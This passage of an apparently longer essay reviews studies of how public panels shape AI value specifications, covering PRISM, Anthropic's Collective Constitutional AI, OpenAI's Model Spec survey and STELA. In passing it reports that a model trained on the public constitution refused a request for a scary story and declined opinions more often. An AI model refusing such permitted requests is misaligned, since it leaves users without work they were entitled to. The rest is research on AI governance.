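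Other panels of 100 came from narrower groups. When only men chose, the American sample as a whole did worse than when 100 people from the full sample chose. When only White people chose, the sample as a whole seemed to do slightly better, but the participants who weren't White did worse. A possible explanation is that White people were the majority, so an all-White panel found the majority's favourite more reliably. An organiser who checked only the public's average satisfaction would not have noticed that the all-White panel left other participants worse off.

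No panel could have pleased most people completely. Even the most popular model for the American sample had only a 45% chance of being a participant's first choice against three other models picked at random, compared with 25% by pure chance. Its share could only be lower against all 20 rivals at once. This is partly because people asked different questions and judged each model on a single reply. But Kirk and colleagues found that even people who had asked nearly the same thing, such as whether God exists, preferred different answers.

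The experiment applies only partly to value specifications. Participants were choosing between finished products, which differed in style and competence as well as in values. They rated longer replies higher and refusals lower. They also agreed much more about competence than about values. When asked beforehand how important various features were, they gave factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness average scores of 86 to 89 out of 100, with little spread. They gave a model sharing their values an average of 54, with answers scattered across the scale. So the choice of panel probably matters little for a rule about factual accuracy, and more for a rule about whose moral outlook the model should reflect.

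PRISM also suggests that when panel members write their own prompts, changing the membership changes the questions as well as the preferences. Women and non-binary people raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men did, older people asked more about elections and travel, and Americans asked about abortion more than people from any other region. The subject then affected which model did best. Zephyr-7b did well in controversial conversations and badly in open-ended ones, while Anthropic's Claude 2 did the reverse. Giving both groups the same prompts, as Ali and colleagues did, keeps the questions the same.

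### Differences between countries and within them

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) tested whether nationality matters more than anything else, as developers who sell one chatbot worldwide might expect. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people for the study, with nationally representative samples of 3,000 in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India.

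Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for writing help or gift ideas, and picked the best of four answers to each. Most of the prompts tested one of two contrasts that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel had found in the World Values Survey. One is between "traditional" values (religion, family and authority) and "secular-rational" values (reason and social change). The other is between "survival" values (economic and physical security) and "self-expression" values (personal autonomy). For each prompt, two answers leaned towards opposite sides, a third was balanced, and the fourth was the standard answer from Meta's Llama model. Zhang and colleagues scored each choice 0, 0.5 or 1 and averaged each person's scores.

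The five countries' distributions looked much alike, with most people near the middle and a wide spread on both sides. They didn't show the contrasts between countries that appear in the World Values Survey. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because the prompts were ordinary and non-political, whereas the survey covers God, abortion and national pride. Whatever the reason, an organiser can't safely assume that a country with traditional answers in an opinion survey wants a traditional chatbot. Ali and colleagues' regression also found no significant difference between German and American raters on any of the five qualities.

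The countries did not necessarily want the same thing. The main analysis left out every case in which someone picked the standard Llama answer. Americans picked it 61% of the time, Italians 53%, the French 51%, Brazilians 45% and Indians 35%. The gap of 26 percentage points between the United States and India matters a good deal to developers because it bears on whether people like what the model already does. Values could explain the gap, but so could tone or something that changed when translators put the English answers into other languages.

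The findings favour recruiting a varied panel within each country over adding countries and taking a few people from each. They don't show that one country's panel can represent the world. They cover only five countries and two contrasts, and national differences would be easiest to find in politics.

### When the answers on offer are too alike

Raters can also approve only the answers they are shown. Zhang and colleagues gave the same prompts to 21 language models and found that the models' English answers leaned almost entirely towards secular-rational and self-expression values. That range covered only 41% of the preferences people had expressed. When the researchers sampled four answers from a model in the usual way, in 60 to 80% of cases none leaned towards traditional values, or towards survival values when the contrast was with self-expression.

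They then used an extreme panel to test how this affects training. An AI judge replaced the people and always picked the most traditional answer to each PRISM prompt. They trained a small Llama model on these picks with DPO, changing only the source of the answers.

| Where the four answers came from | How often the trained model was more traditional than the original |
|---|---|
| One model, sampled in the usual way | 48.9% |
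| PRISM's original mix of 21 models | 56.3% |
| One model, told to write four answers representing diverse values | 81.2% |

In the top row, a panel made up entirely of committed traditionalists had no effect on the model. If panel membership has little effect in a ratings study, the reason may therefore be that the answers being rated were too similar, even if the groups want quite different things. PRISM's results may understate the panel's importance for this reason. This is less of a problem for Ali and colleagues' results, because they told their model to answer from several political and moral viewpoints.

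Panels that write or vote on statements depend less on what a model produces, at least if members can add their own statements. For panels that rate answers, a one-sentence instruction was enough to make the answers more varied. Zhang and colleagues used that method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 of its prompts, so a researcher could draw many panels from it and compare their choices on identical questions. Its raters are less representative than the survey's, because recruitment fell well short of its demographic targets and everyone needed some English.

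### Telling a real difference from noise

Suppose a developer asks 100 women and 100 men what a chatbot should do, and the two groups' answers lead to different constitutions. The difference might come from gender, but it might also come from the particular people who took part or from whoever turned their answers into principles.

Chance in who is selected can affect the results considerably, even with 100 people. When Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 PRISM participants at random and ranked the models by their ratings, the top ten models were almost tied. This casts doubt on some of the regional differences in the same data. The model mistral-7b rose seven places among participants from Africa, and llama-7b fell seven places among those from Asia. But the dataset had only 118 people from Africa and 60 from Asia, so random variation could account for much of these changes.

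Drafting also adds noise. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) studied Inverse Constitutional AI, a technique in which a language model reads pairs of answers along with people's choices between them, and proposes principles that would explain those choices. The researchers then check how well the principles predict choices that the model hasn't seen.

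Clifford and colleagues had two models, DeepSeek V3.1 and GPT-4o mini, draft principles from the same PRISM data. The two lists predicted unseen choices almost equally well, at 65.7% and 66.0%, but they favoured different kinds of answers. DeepSeek's principles favoured answers that show understanding of the user's concern and pay attention to relationships. GPT-4o mini's favoured answers that invite the user to say more or give practical advice about cleaning and cash flow. A reader who didn't know the lists' source could easily think they expressed the wishes of two different publics. The researchers chose this pair because the lists were so close in accuracy, so the example shows that this can happen, but not how often.

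The same principles can lead to different choices, depending on the model and the run. Clifford and colleagues gave the same principles to six models and asked which of two answers each principle favoured. When two models both treated a principle as applicable, they picked the same answer 72% of the time. When one model repeated the task, it picked the same answer 80.5% of the time. Random choices would match 50% of the time.

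It follows that a developer who wants to compare two panels should use the same model and the same instructions to draft both specifications, and the same model to apply them. The comparison should also rest on what the specifications lead a model to do, because two texts can differ in wording and have the same effect. One simple measure is the share of test prompts on which two specifications lead to different choices. Call this $d$. If $A$ and $A'$ are two drafts from the women's panel, and $B$ and $B'$ are two drafts from the men's, then the difference left over after allowing for drafting noise is roughly

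$$d(A,B) - \frac{d(A,A') + d(B,B')}{2}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the women's and men's specifications differ on 26% of the prompts, two drafts from the women's panel differ on 21%, and two from the men's panel differ on 19%. Drafts from the same panel then differ on 20% on average, which leaves about 6 of the 26 points for the panels to explain. A developer who made only one draft per panel would attribute all 26 points to the panels and overstate their effect about fourfold. Clifford and colleagues used reruns to measure how consistently a model applies principles, not how much its drafts vary, so projects can't yet assume a standard figure for drafting noise and would each have to measure their own.

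Redrafting doesn't account for chance differences in who was picked for each panel. To account for those, the developer can pool all 200 people's answers, split them at random into two mixed panels of 100, draft a specification from each and measure $d$ again. Suppose they do this 19 times. If gender makes no difference, the real split between women and men is one more random split, with a 1 in 20 chance of producing the largest gap of the twenty. If it does produce the largest, gender probably matters. The test accounts for noise from both selection and drafting, because both affect the mixed panels. It needs 40 drafts in total, which cost little compared with recruiting 200 people.

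Ali and colleagues' study would benefit from a similar check, comparing two models trained on random halves of the liberal raters. The 0.049 difference between liberals and conservatives would mean very little if those two models also differed by about 0.04, but it would be reliable if they differed by 0.01.

Researchers can regroup people's answers into new panels only if each person answered alone. Once members have discussed the question, their answers depend partly on the other members, and nobody can know what a woman from an all-women panel would have said after a day of discussion with men. A developer who wants to compare panels that deliberate needs several of each kind, because two all-women panels may also reach different conclusions.

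## One joint panel for everyone

Anthropic and OpenAI have each used a joint panel to consult the public about a whole specification.

### Recruiting a thousand Americans

Anthropic ran Collective Constitutional AI in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation. According to Anthropic's post that year, also titled *Collective Constitutional AI*, they considered finding participants through social media advertising or AI affinity groups such as Black in AI and Women in Machine Learning, but chose a representative sample of US adults as a manageable first step. A survey company recruited 1,002 people, balanced by age, gender, income and geography. There was no quota for race because the company's tools didn't track it.

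The researchers also screened out people who knew little about AI. Participants had to have discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and read news about it in the past four months. Pilot runs without this screen had produced spam and off-topic statements. The researchers assumed the screen would not bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But having heard of ChatGPT is a much weaker requirement than the ones they set, and people who failed the screen may well have had different worries about AI from those who passed.

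Participants voted on a version of Polis with one modification, which required them to cast 30 votes before adding a statement of their own. The researchers supplied 21 seed statements as examples, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

The Collective Intelligence Project moderated the submissions using criteria set in advance, which left 275 statements. Many of the statements it removed were duplicates, nonsense or abuse. Others, such as "The AI should report illegal activity", asked for something the researchers thought a constitution couldn't deliver, since a chatbot in 2023 had no way to report anything. An AI agent with email access can make such a report, so the same criterion might allow that statement today.

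The researchers thought it unlikely that 21 seed statements among 275 statements made much difference, because only the earliest voters were especially likely to see them. But nine of the 21 appear in the final constitution in much the same words, some merged with similar submissions. Participants might have written most of these nine anyway, since several concern harm or racism, which other people also raised. The only way to know would be to run the process again with different seeds.

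### Counting agreement by opinion group

Polis then placed each participant on a two-dimensional map using principal components analysis, which finds the directions along which people's votes differ most. A second algorithm, k-means, clustered participants who were close together on the map into two opinion groups, A and B.

The researchers ranked the statements by group-aware consensus (GAC), which is meant to stop a large group from simply outvoting a small one. The score for a statement $s$ is

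$$\text{GAC}(s)=\prod_{g\in G}P(\text{agree}\mid g,s)$$

Here $G$ is the set of opinion groups, and $P(\text{agree}\mid g,s)$ is the estimated chance that a random member of group $g$ votes "agree" on statement $s$. The score is the product of these chances across all groups, so it is 1 if everyone agrees and 0 if any group has no members who agree.

Statements needed a score of about 0.723 to get into the constitution. If two groups support a statement equally, each needs about 85% agreement, because $0.85^2 \approx 0.723$. If one group is unanimous, the other needs only about 72%. Suppose group A makes up four-fifths of a panel, and 98% of A and 60% of B agree with a statement. About 90% of the whole panel agrees, but the score is only 0.59, so the statement fails.

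The cut-off came from the length of Anthropic's own constitution, which had 58 principles that the researchers broke down into 95 distinct ideas. They took the public's statements in order of GAC, highest first, until they also had 95 ideas, then merged overlapping ones, which left 75 principles. They matched the number of ideas mainly to make training more likely to work and the two constitutions easier to compare. If Anthropic's constitution had been longer, public statements with lower GAC would also have been included.

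The exact cut-off mattered because many statements scored close to it. The median score was 0.70, which means 84% agreement in each group if support was equal, about one point short of the cut-off. There were too few votes to measure support that precisely, so chance partly determined which borderline statements got in. If the votes had been spread evenly over the 275 statements, each would have received about 139, or about 70 from each of two equal-sized groups. With 70 votes and 85% agreement, the margin of error is about 8 points either way.

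### What got in and what fell out

About half of the concepts in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public version put more weight on objectivity and impartiality, with principles such as choosing the response that is "as unbiased and objective as possible, regardless of topic". It included a principle favoring responses that suit people with disabilities, whom Anthropic's did not specifically mention. It more often described what the model should do than what it should avoid. Some of Anthropic's principles had no close match in the public version, such as preferring responses that would be unobjectionable if shared with children.

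Some statements failed because few people liked them, including "AI should have emotion" and "AI should be an ordained minister". Others failed because the two opinion groups disagreed about them. The researchers give two opposing seed statements as examples, one putting the common good before individual preferences or rights and the other putting individual liberty before collective welfare. They had marked eight of their seed statements as potentially controversial, and seven of those have no close counterpart in the constitution, including statements on free speech, marginalised communities and support for democracy.

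The shares of people agreeing and disagreeing with the median statement were 75 percentage points apart. *Collective Constitutional AI* takes this as a sign that public participation could transcend partisan divides. That seems too optimistic, because many of the statements are so general that it's hard to imagine anyone opposing them. For example, one principle in the final constitution is to choose the response that "has the most good qualities", and another is to choose the one that is "most acceptable". The researchers note that people may agree on a principle but disagree on how to apply it. They also left the model to decide what to do when principles conflict, and political disagreements would reappear in those decisions.

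### The model trained on the public constitution

The researchers trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions. The models scored about the same on language and mathematics tests, and human raters found them equally helpful. On a test of social stereotypes, the model with the public constitution was less biased in all nine categories, and disability showed one of the larger improvements. Anthropic called the overall difference clear but small.

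The public model was also more likely to answer some controversial questions of fact. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why the landing was real, while the other model declined to give a view. When the researchers asked for a very scary story about death, the public model refused and the other model wrote one. The public constitution has a principle favouring the response that is "least scary", but the participants who agreed with that statement were probably not thinking of people who enjoy horror stories.

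On political survey questions, the public model's answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less similar to Americans' answers than the other model's were, for every group from very conservative to very liberal. The researchers think this is because the public model declined to give an opinion more often. A representative panel that asks for impartiality can therefore produce a model that doesn't share the panel's opinions.

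The experiment provides little evidence about how a panel's make-up changes the result, because it had only one public panel, which it compared with a document written by Anthropic's staff. It probably also understates the difference between the two constitutions' effects, because both models trained on the same prompts, some of which were unrelated to the public's principles. Anthropic later called this a likely mistake.

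### OpenAI's survey of 2025

OpenAI started from an existing specification and asked where the public disagreed with it. It recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. The other 18 countries therefore had an average of about 37 participants each, which is too few to say what people in any one country want. Participants had to read English, though they could explain their choices in their own language. This requirement also makes the panel less representative, because Mexicans who read English well enough to judge a chatbot's answers, for example, are likely to be better educated than other Mexicans.

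Participants saw 5 to 20 prompts for which people might reasonably want different things from a chatbot. Each prompt came with three answers written to reflect different realistic opinions and one from the model GPT-4o. Participants ranked the four answers and explained their ranking, without having to read the Model Spec. OpenAI then asked a reasoning model to rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, and compared the two rankings.

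On average, people agreed with this "Model Spec Ranker" about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were mostly about the limits of speech on topics such as political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure measures support for the Model Spec only indirectly. As OpenAI acknowledges, the ranker had already been trained on data about human preferences, which probably influenced how it interpreted the text. Some of the agreement may come from that training rather than from the Model Spec. An average can also hide an unhappy minority. It would be 80% if everyone agreed with the ranker 80% of the time, but also if four-fifths of people agreed with it 95% of the time and the rest only 20% of the time.

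OpenAI tried two ways of turning the gaps into changes. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, proposed new wording and kept the changes that brought the ranker closer to the crowd. In the other, a researcher read the responses, drafted changes and had a model check whether participants' explanations supported them. The researcher noticed things that the automated method missed, such as that people would want a chatbot to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, but the researcher's method would be hard to use with a much larger panel.

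Staff then adopted some proposals, deferred others and rejected the rest on principle or as impractical. They also considered risks that a person ranking single answers would have no reason to think about, such as the risk that a permissive rule on political content would make mass manipulation easier. OpenAI did not take the final proposals back to the participants, so nobody knows whether the participants would have recognised them as their own.

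OpenAI acted only on the survey preferences that were shared across the crowd. It says the disagreements it left aside matter, and some reveal "cultural divides where no single default will satisfy everyone". It hopes to study them later and suggests that future work could define several defaults for people with different values. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) has since released a dataset that pairs contested prompts with the criteria people used to judge the answers, partly so that others can study such differences.

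### Is this majority rule?

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* objects that Collective Constitutional AI is a form of majority rule, because the principles most participants chose would govern the model for everybody, including users who reject them. It gives as examples two statements on which groups A and B strongly disagreed, one about prioritising the needs of marginalised communities and one about putting the common good first.

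These two examples count against the objection, because neither statement got into the constitution. GAC prevented a majority from adding a principle that the other opinion group strongly opposed. The objection is stronger against OpenAI's survey. Its automated method looked for changes that improved agreement with the crowd as a whole, and a change can do that while pleasing 70% of people and annoying 30%.

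Under GAC, a minority can block a principle but can't get one adopted. If 95% of group B and 60% of group A want a principle, it scores 0.57 and fails, however much it matters to B. When the subject comes up, the model's behaviour will then depend on its other principles and the rest of its training, most of which the developer chose. Similarly, in OpenAI's survey, the existing text of the Model Spec stayed in place if the crowd was divided. So a stricter test of consensus protects people from having others' principles imposed on them, but it leaves more decisions to the developer.

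No counting rule addresses the part of the objection about everyone having to use the same model. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* suggests letting users set some of their own AI's values. A panel would then have less to settle, but somebody would still have to decide which values users may change.

It's also uncertain how often GAC made any difference. A statement with 90% support in both groups does well under any reasonable rule. The votes are public, so anyone can rank the same statements by pooled agreement and see which principles change.

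### Small groups spread across opinion groups

GAC protects opinion groups, and a demographic group may not form one. Suppose a panel of 1,000 includes 50 people from a small religious community. All 50 reject a statement that 90% of the other members agree with. Pooled support is 85.5%, but the GAC depends on which opinion groups the 50 people are assigned to.

| Where the 50 people are | Agreement in the two opinion groups | GAC | Passes 0.723? |
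|---|---|---|---|
| 25 in each of two groups of 500 | 85.5% and 85.5% | 0.731 | Yes |
| All in one of two groups of 500 | 81% and 90% | 0.729 | Yes |
| All in a group of 150, with 850 in the other | 60% and 90% | 0.540 | No |

In the top row, the constitution includes a principle that every member of the community rejects. The same happens in the middle row, even though all 50 members are in the same opinion group, because that group also contains 450 other people. The community can block the statement only when it makes up a large part of a small cluster. If everyone else on the panel agreed, a community spread evenly across both groups could be unanimously opposed and still lose as long as it made up less than 15% of the panel. Counting the community as its own group would reduce the score to zero.

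People in such a community could be placed in the same small cluster if they voted differently from everyone else on many statements. But a clustering method based on the biggest differences in a thousand people's votes is unlikely to separate out 50 people who are unusual on three statements about religion, even though those may be the statements on which they most need protection.

Nobody has reported whether this happened in Collective Constitutional AI. The researchers chose not to break the votes down by demographic group, saying they wanted to protect privacy and didn't want to claim that participants spoke for their demographic. They also said that such an analysis could help ensure that marginalised people were represented. The analysis is impossible for race because nobody recorded participants' race.

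A newer method tries to include unusual views from the start. In *Beyond Preferences*, Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) took statements PRISM participants had written about how AI should behave and split them into separate principles. They clustered these by meaning, using a "proportionally fair" method designed to represent groups with different values. They assumed each cluster should stand for at least three principles, so a view that only a handful of people expressed could still become a candidate. A small group can therefore propose a principle, whereas under GAC it can at best block other people's proposals.

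The last step partly undoes this. Bell and colleagues scored each candidate principle by how close its meaning was to the centre of all the others, as a rough measure of consensus, and kept the highest scorers. This works against unusual principles, which are by definition far from the centre. People did find the finished constitution more pluralistic than one made with Inverse Constitutional AI, but that method uses only people's choices between answers, so the comparison isn't demanding.

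### Proposals for larger and more permanent panels

Both companies consulted the public as a research project. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, again written by its own staff. Two proposals from 2026 would give a joint panel a more permanent role.

The 100-member council that Frazier proposes would serve for two years and choose three constitutions from submitted drafts. AI companies and research organisations could submit drafts, as could members of the public who collected 100,000 signatures. A government body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would test how models trained on these drafts behaved. Frazier wants the council to be representative of the country so that narrow interests do not dominate.

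With 100 seats, a simple lottery can't guarantee that. A group that makes up 5% of the population would get five seats on average, but it has about a 12% chance of getting two or fewer. A group that makes up 1% has a 37% chance of getting none. Quotas can fix this for a few traits, but they create the unequal chances described earlier. Choosing three constitutions could help minorities, since one of the three might suit them better. But if a majority vote fills each place separately, the same majority can choose all three. The signature rule also favours large or well-organised groups.

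The council would represent fewer people than it affects. Frazier expects companies and other organisations to prefer models that meet the federal standard, so the council's choices would also affect US residents who are not citizens, and probably users abroad.

In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore calls for a global constitution, produced in three stages. First, companies such as OpenAI, Google and Meta would use their chatbots to ask people everywhere what AI should and shouldn't do. Next, people would discuss the draft with one another online. Finally, local and national citizens' assemblies would feed their results into a global assembly, which could ratify, amend or replace the draft.

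The first stage is feasible, since Anthropic used an AI to interview nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries within a week in 2025. But it would mostly reach people who already use chatbots. Landemore accepts that they may be unrepresentative and that the draft would have limited legitimacy. She also cites an *Economist* investigation that found AI models tend to compress the world's moral diversity. Models that summarise the answers could therefore lose some of the disagreement. She would publish the results by region to show differences, such as a Western emphasis on data privacy and a greater emphasis on development in Africa and India.

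In *What If We Fired All the Politicians?*, Landemore favours choosing an assembly by a lottery in which everyone has one ticket. If the assembly is large enough, women get about half the seats and every group gets seats in proportion to its size. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, call for a global assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of AI companies and governments. This assembly would address the speed of AI development, but its membership raises the same problem as that of a panel on values.

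If seats in a global assembly were allocated by population, Americans would get about 4% of them, compared with a third of the places in OpenAI's survey. Hundreds of small countries and peoples would have one seat or none. The national assemblies in Landemore's plan would give some of them a separate voice, but then the global assembly would have to decide whether a recommendation from India should count for more than one from Iceland.

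## Separate panels for separate groups

A small group on a joint panel may have too few members to raise its concerns or vote them into the specification. Organisers can instead give each group its own panel. Organisers who do this hope that the group will have enough seats to be heard, that its members can speak without first explaining themselves to a majority, and that they will raise needs a general panel would miss.

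Simple probability supports the point about seats. Suppose a group makes up 3% of the population, and one in five of its members would raise a certain concern that nobody else would. If each panel member has a chance $p$ of raising it, the chance that at least one of $n$ members does so is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

On a separate panel of 12, $p$ is 0.2 and the chance is 93%. On a joint panel of 44 people drawn at random, $p$ is $0.03 \times 0.2 = 0.006$ and the chance is 23%. The joint panel would need about 445 members to reach a 93% chance.

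If 1,000 people submit statements online, someone will almost certainly raise the concern. But the statement needs votes from people who know nothing about the problem, and under group-aware consensus it can fail just because too many of them choose "pass". Voters on a separate panel are more likely to understand the problem.

Separate panels may help participants speak freely. Soni, Raman and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *CALMA*, warn that group discussions can reproduce the power relations of the wider society, and suggest smaller sessions built around particular experiences. In a mixed group, a Black participant who dislikes a chatbot's answer about schools may have to persuade the others that a problem exists before anyone discusses a better answer.

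A fair test of these claims would give joint and separate panels the same material. None of the projects below did that, but they show what separate panels produce.

### How STELA worked

Google DeepMind researchers ran *STELA* (Bergman, Marchal and colleagues, 2024), a four-step process, between December 2022 and March 2023, in the first months after ChatGPT's release. They recruited 44 people in the United States and held a separate set of discussions with each of four groups: 12 women, 12 Southeast Asian, 11 African American and 9 Latino participants. Each set consisted of two online focus groups of four to six people.

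1. For each group, an expert on online abuse listed themes and examples of harmful speech about its members. The researchers used these themes to prompt a language model to write conversations between a user and a chatbot. They picked 6 to 10 per session, favouring ambiguous ones over those that were plainly harmful or harmless.
2. Participants rated the chatbot's answers for appropriateness on a seven-point scale, each working alone. They then discussed the answers for 90 minutes with a moderator and rated them again.
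3. Two researchers turned the participants' objections and suggestions into rules. When someone said an answer "came off as judgmental and mean", for example, they wrote a rule against being rude or judgemental. They merged similar rules from different groups, which left 38.
4. Experts on each group checked that its rules were faithful to what participants had said.

Nobody voted on the rules, and participants didn't have to agree with one another. A rule stayed in even if only one of the two researchers had noted it. The ruleset therefore records what somebody in a group objected to, but not how many members shared the objection.

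STELA also gave its groups fewer seats than a large joint panel would have. A representative panel of 1,000 Americans would include about 500 women and more than 100 Black members, while STELA's groups for women and Black participants had 12 and 11. STELA's participants got more time to speak, however. In a 90-minute session with four to six people, each could speak for 15 to 22 minutes on average, which is long enough to explain an objection. But a concern that only one member in twenty would raise has less than a 50% chance of coming up among 12 people.

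### What the four groups asked for

Bergman and colleagues compared the 38 rules with Anthropic's rules for Claude, Meta's for Llama 2, and DeepMind's for an earlier chatbot called Sparrow. They sorted all the rules into ten categories, placing some in more than one. Rules in the "humble" category require the chatbot to admit uncertainty and avoid unfounded assumptions.

| Share of each ruleset | Claude | Sparrow | Llama 2 | STELA |
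|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 0% | 4.2% | 0% | 21.3% |
| Helpful | 4.9% | 16.7% | 6.7% | 19.1% |
| Humble | 4.9% | 4.2% | 0% | 12.8% |
| Factual | 2.4% | 8.3% | 6.7% | 10.6% |
| Honest | 15.9% | 20.8% | 0% | 10.6% |
| Harmless | 30.5% | 37.5% | 73.3% | 10.6% |

The largest contrast in STELA's favour is on impartiality, but organisers may not need separate panels to find it. The joint panel in Collective Constitutional AI also put more weight on impartiality than Anthropic's staff had. Both results suggest that members of the public differ from developers, whether they sit on separate or joint panels.

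Some of the other contrasts may come from the conversations the researchers chose. They left out the most toxic material, so participants had less reason to ask for rules against it. Privacy and other human rights appear in the Claude and Llama 2 rules but not in STELA's, perhaps because the conversations were about offensive speech.

In the discussions, participants explained why an answer was bad, which a count of rules by category would not show. In one conversation, a user from rural Southeast Asia asked about a scholarship for a computer science PhD, and the chatbot said that five years in industry meant the user was no longer underprivileged. A Southeast Asian participant worried that a hasty answer like this could discourage someone from pursuing higher education. In another, the chatbot blamed the shortage of African Americans in the technology industry on the digital divide. An African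 American participant said the answer was partly correct but left out the poorer services that states provide to Black schools. Women discussing an answer about the wage gap objected that it left out women who can't or choose not to have children.

All four groups wanted the chatbot to give accurate information backed by sources and to avoid stereotypes, personal opinions and assumptions about the user. Some rules came from only one group each. Latino participants wanted the chatbot to avoid the term "illegal aliens", African American participants didn't want it to infer race from skin colour, and Southeast Asian participants asked that it not denigrate a group's customs.

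The differences in emphasis that Bergman and colleagues also describe are less convincing. For example, helpfulness accounted for 8 of the 30 entries in the Southeast Asian groups' list but only 2 of the 21 in the women's. A chi-squared test, which measures how far counts depart from what one would expect if every group had the same mix, gives about 11 for the full table of groups and categories. Chance alone would give about 21 on average. This is only a rough guide, because the counts are small and one merged rule can count for several groups. Still, the evidence that the groups wanted different things comes from a few specific rules rather than the overall balance of their lists.

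### Different groups saw different material

Even those specific rules may not have come from separating the groups. Before any Latino participant spoke, the expert had already listed calling people "illegals" as a harmful theme, and the researchers had asked in one prompt for answers suggesting that Latino people might be undocumented. Given the same conversations, a mixed panel might have written the same rule about "illegal aliens". The Southeast Asian groups might have too, but they discussed different conversations.

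In each group's first session, the researchers asked participants what was missing from the material, and they used the answers to choose conversations for the second session. This made the second session more relevant to each group but made the groups harder to compare.

STELA had no joint panel, so we can't tell which of the 38 rules a joint panel would have missed. It also didn't test whether people spoke more freely in separate groups, which would require comparing who spoke and what they held back in a mixed group. A Finnish experiment examined equality of voice, but it grouped people by opinion instead of by demographics. A repeat of STELA could show all the conversations to four separate groups and four mixed groups of the same size, and have researchers write the rules without knowing which group made each comment.

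Soni and colleagues came closer to a fair comparison by giving two groups the same task. They recruited 11 students from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), all US citizens, and 15 professionals from India. Both groups tried a chatbot meant to help high-school students in India learn history and labelled the values they saw in its answers. Each group then met separately to agree on the qualities that mattered.

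The two groups' lists overlapped a good deal. Both groups wanted sources, empathy and explanations at the student's level. The Indian group's longer list also included challenging a false premise in a question and not telling students how to think. Members of both groups labelled answers as biased, but the Indians mostly meant religious and colonial bias, while the MIT students were more concerned with race and culture. On a joint panel, everyone could vote for a rule against bias without noticing that they meant different things by the word.

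However, participants chose their own questions, so the Indian group asked about Kashmir and colonial rule while the MIT group asked about Malcolm X and the American South. The Indian group also met online and lost time to technical problems, so the differences can't be attributed to nationality alone. The two groups again had no joint panel.

The pilot also found plenty of disagreement within each group, which is relevant to the criticism that separate panels treat groups as uniform. MIT students' descriptions of the same answer about Thanksgiving ranged from "neutral but nuanced" to "racially biased". The Indian participants disagreed about whether they had reached a consensus, and some blamed their own inflexibility.

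### Constitutions written by communities

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Community Models* describes tools that let any community write a constitution for its own chatbot. Members propose principles and vote on them through Polis, and the tools keep the principles that have high group-aware consensus within the community. The model applies the constitution without being retrained. It checks each user's question against the constitution, drafts an answer, evaluates the draft against the principles and revises it.

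The communities wanted different things from their chatbots. Sri Lankan journalists who cover technology policy wanted a chatbot fluent in Sinhala, Tamil and English. Their constitution emphasised knowledge of local government, data protection in line with Sri Lankan law, and local examples to explain technical ideas. A group of Nigerian influencers wanted help with misinformation, privacy and respect for the country's cultures and religions. Their chatbot was meant to warn them about ethical red lines and suggest local solutions before outside ones.

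The third community, Second Life Project, consists of people returning from long prison sentences. Its constitution required the chatbot to consider the psychological effects of imprisonment and how parole officers work, and always to recommend consulting a lawyer before contact with a parole officer. According to the group's entry in the *Community Model Library*, the project's public catalogue, it wanted these rules because parole departments employ the therapists available to these people, and the therapists can pass on what they hear to parole agents. The group had asked Claude and ChatGPT what someone on parole for life should do after a drink-driving charge, and found the answers much like the parole department's standard advice.

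This is the best example in these projects of a need that a general panel would probably miss. Few people know that what someone tells a therapist can reach their parole agent, and a rule about it would mean little to most voters. But the group may have found this need by testing real questions rather than by voting separately. The advice about lawyers already appears in the catalogue entry, next to the questions members had tried. A joint panel might have found the same problem if it had invited a few former prisoners to test a chatbot and report back.

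Someone could fairly easily check whether the constitution improved the answers. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Community Model Library* also offers a chatbot that follows the constitution from Collective Constitutional AI. Former prisoners could compare both chatbots' answers to the same parole questions without knowing which chatbot gave which answer.

All three communities finished their constitutions, but members often made little use of the chatbots. The Collective Intelligence Project suggests several reasons. Most people use AI alone, and someone who wants a different answer can tell ChatGPT what they need. People also found it easier to agree on abstract values such as fairness than to say what existing chatbots did badly. A constitution full of abstract values gives people little reason to switch from the chatbots they already use.

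Low use weakens the case for giving every community its own chatbot, though it doesn't show that the constitutions were wrong. The organisation concluded that collective rules are more useful where individuals can't choose their system, such as in a court, a hospital or a school district. But writing a separate specification doesn't give a group any power over whoever runs the system. Second Life's rule, for example, would do the most good in a chatbot run by a parole department, which has an obvious reason not to adopt it.

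Communities can also supply tests instead of principles. For *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, Hamna, Bhat and colleagues (2026) interviewed five Indian health organisations about the questions people ask, then paid 15 speakers of Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam to write questions for chatbots. One question was what to do when older women at home say a newborn should be breastfed immediately but hospital doctors prevent it. Others were whether eating papaya leaves helps against dengue and whether wearing jeans at night makes women less likely to have children.

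Questions like these show in more detail than a principle about cultural respect does what a chatbot has to handle. But the people who wrote them were not typical of the communities the health organisations serve. Fourteen of the 15 had education beyond high school, and all used chatbots regularly. The study also had no general panel for comparison, and a broad sample of Indians might have raised many of the same questions.

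### Constitutions for whole countries

A country can also act as a separate constituency. Beltoft and colleagues argue that countries building their own "sovereign" models should write constitutions for them, because the models might otherwise reflect the norms of foreign companies. For Denmark, they suggest starting with existing material, including professional ethics and a 2016 survey in which 300,000 Danes put the welfare society, freedom and trust among their top values. Danish and European law would set the minimum. They also point out that Danish values are largely Nordic, so it isn't clear how much a purely Danish panel would add.

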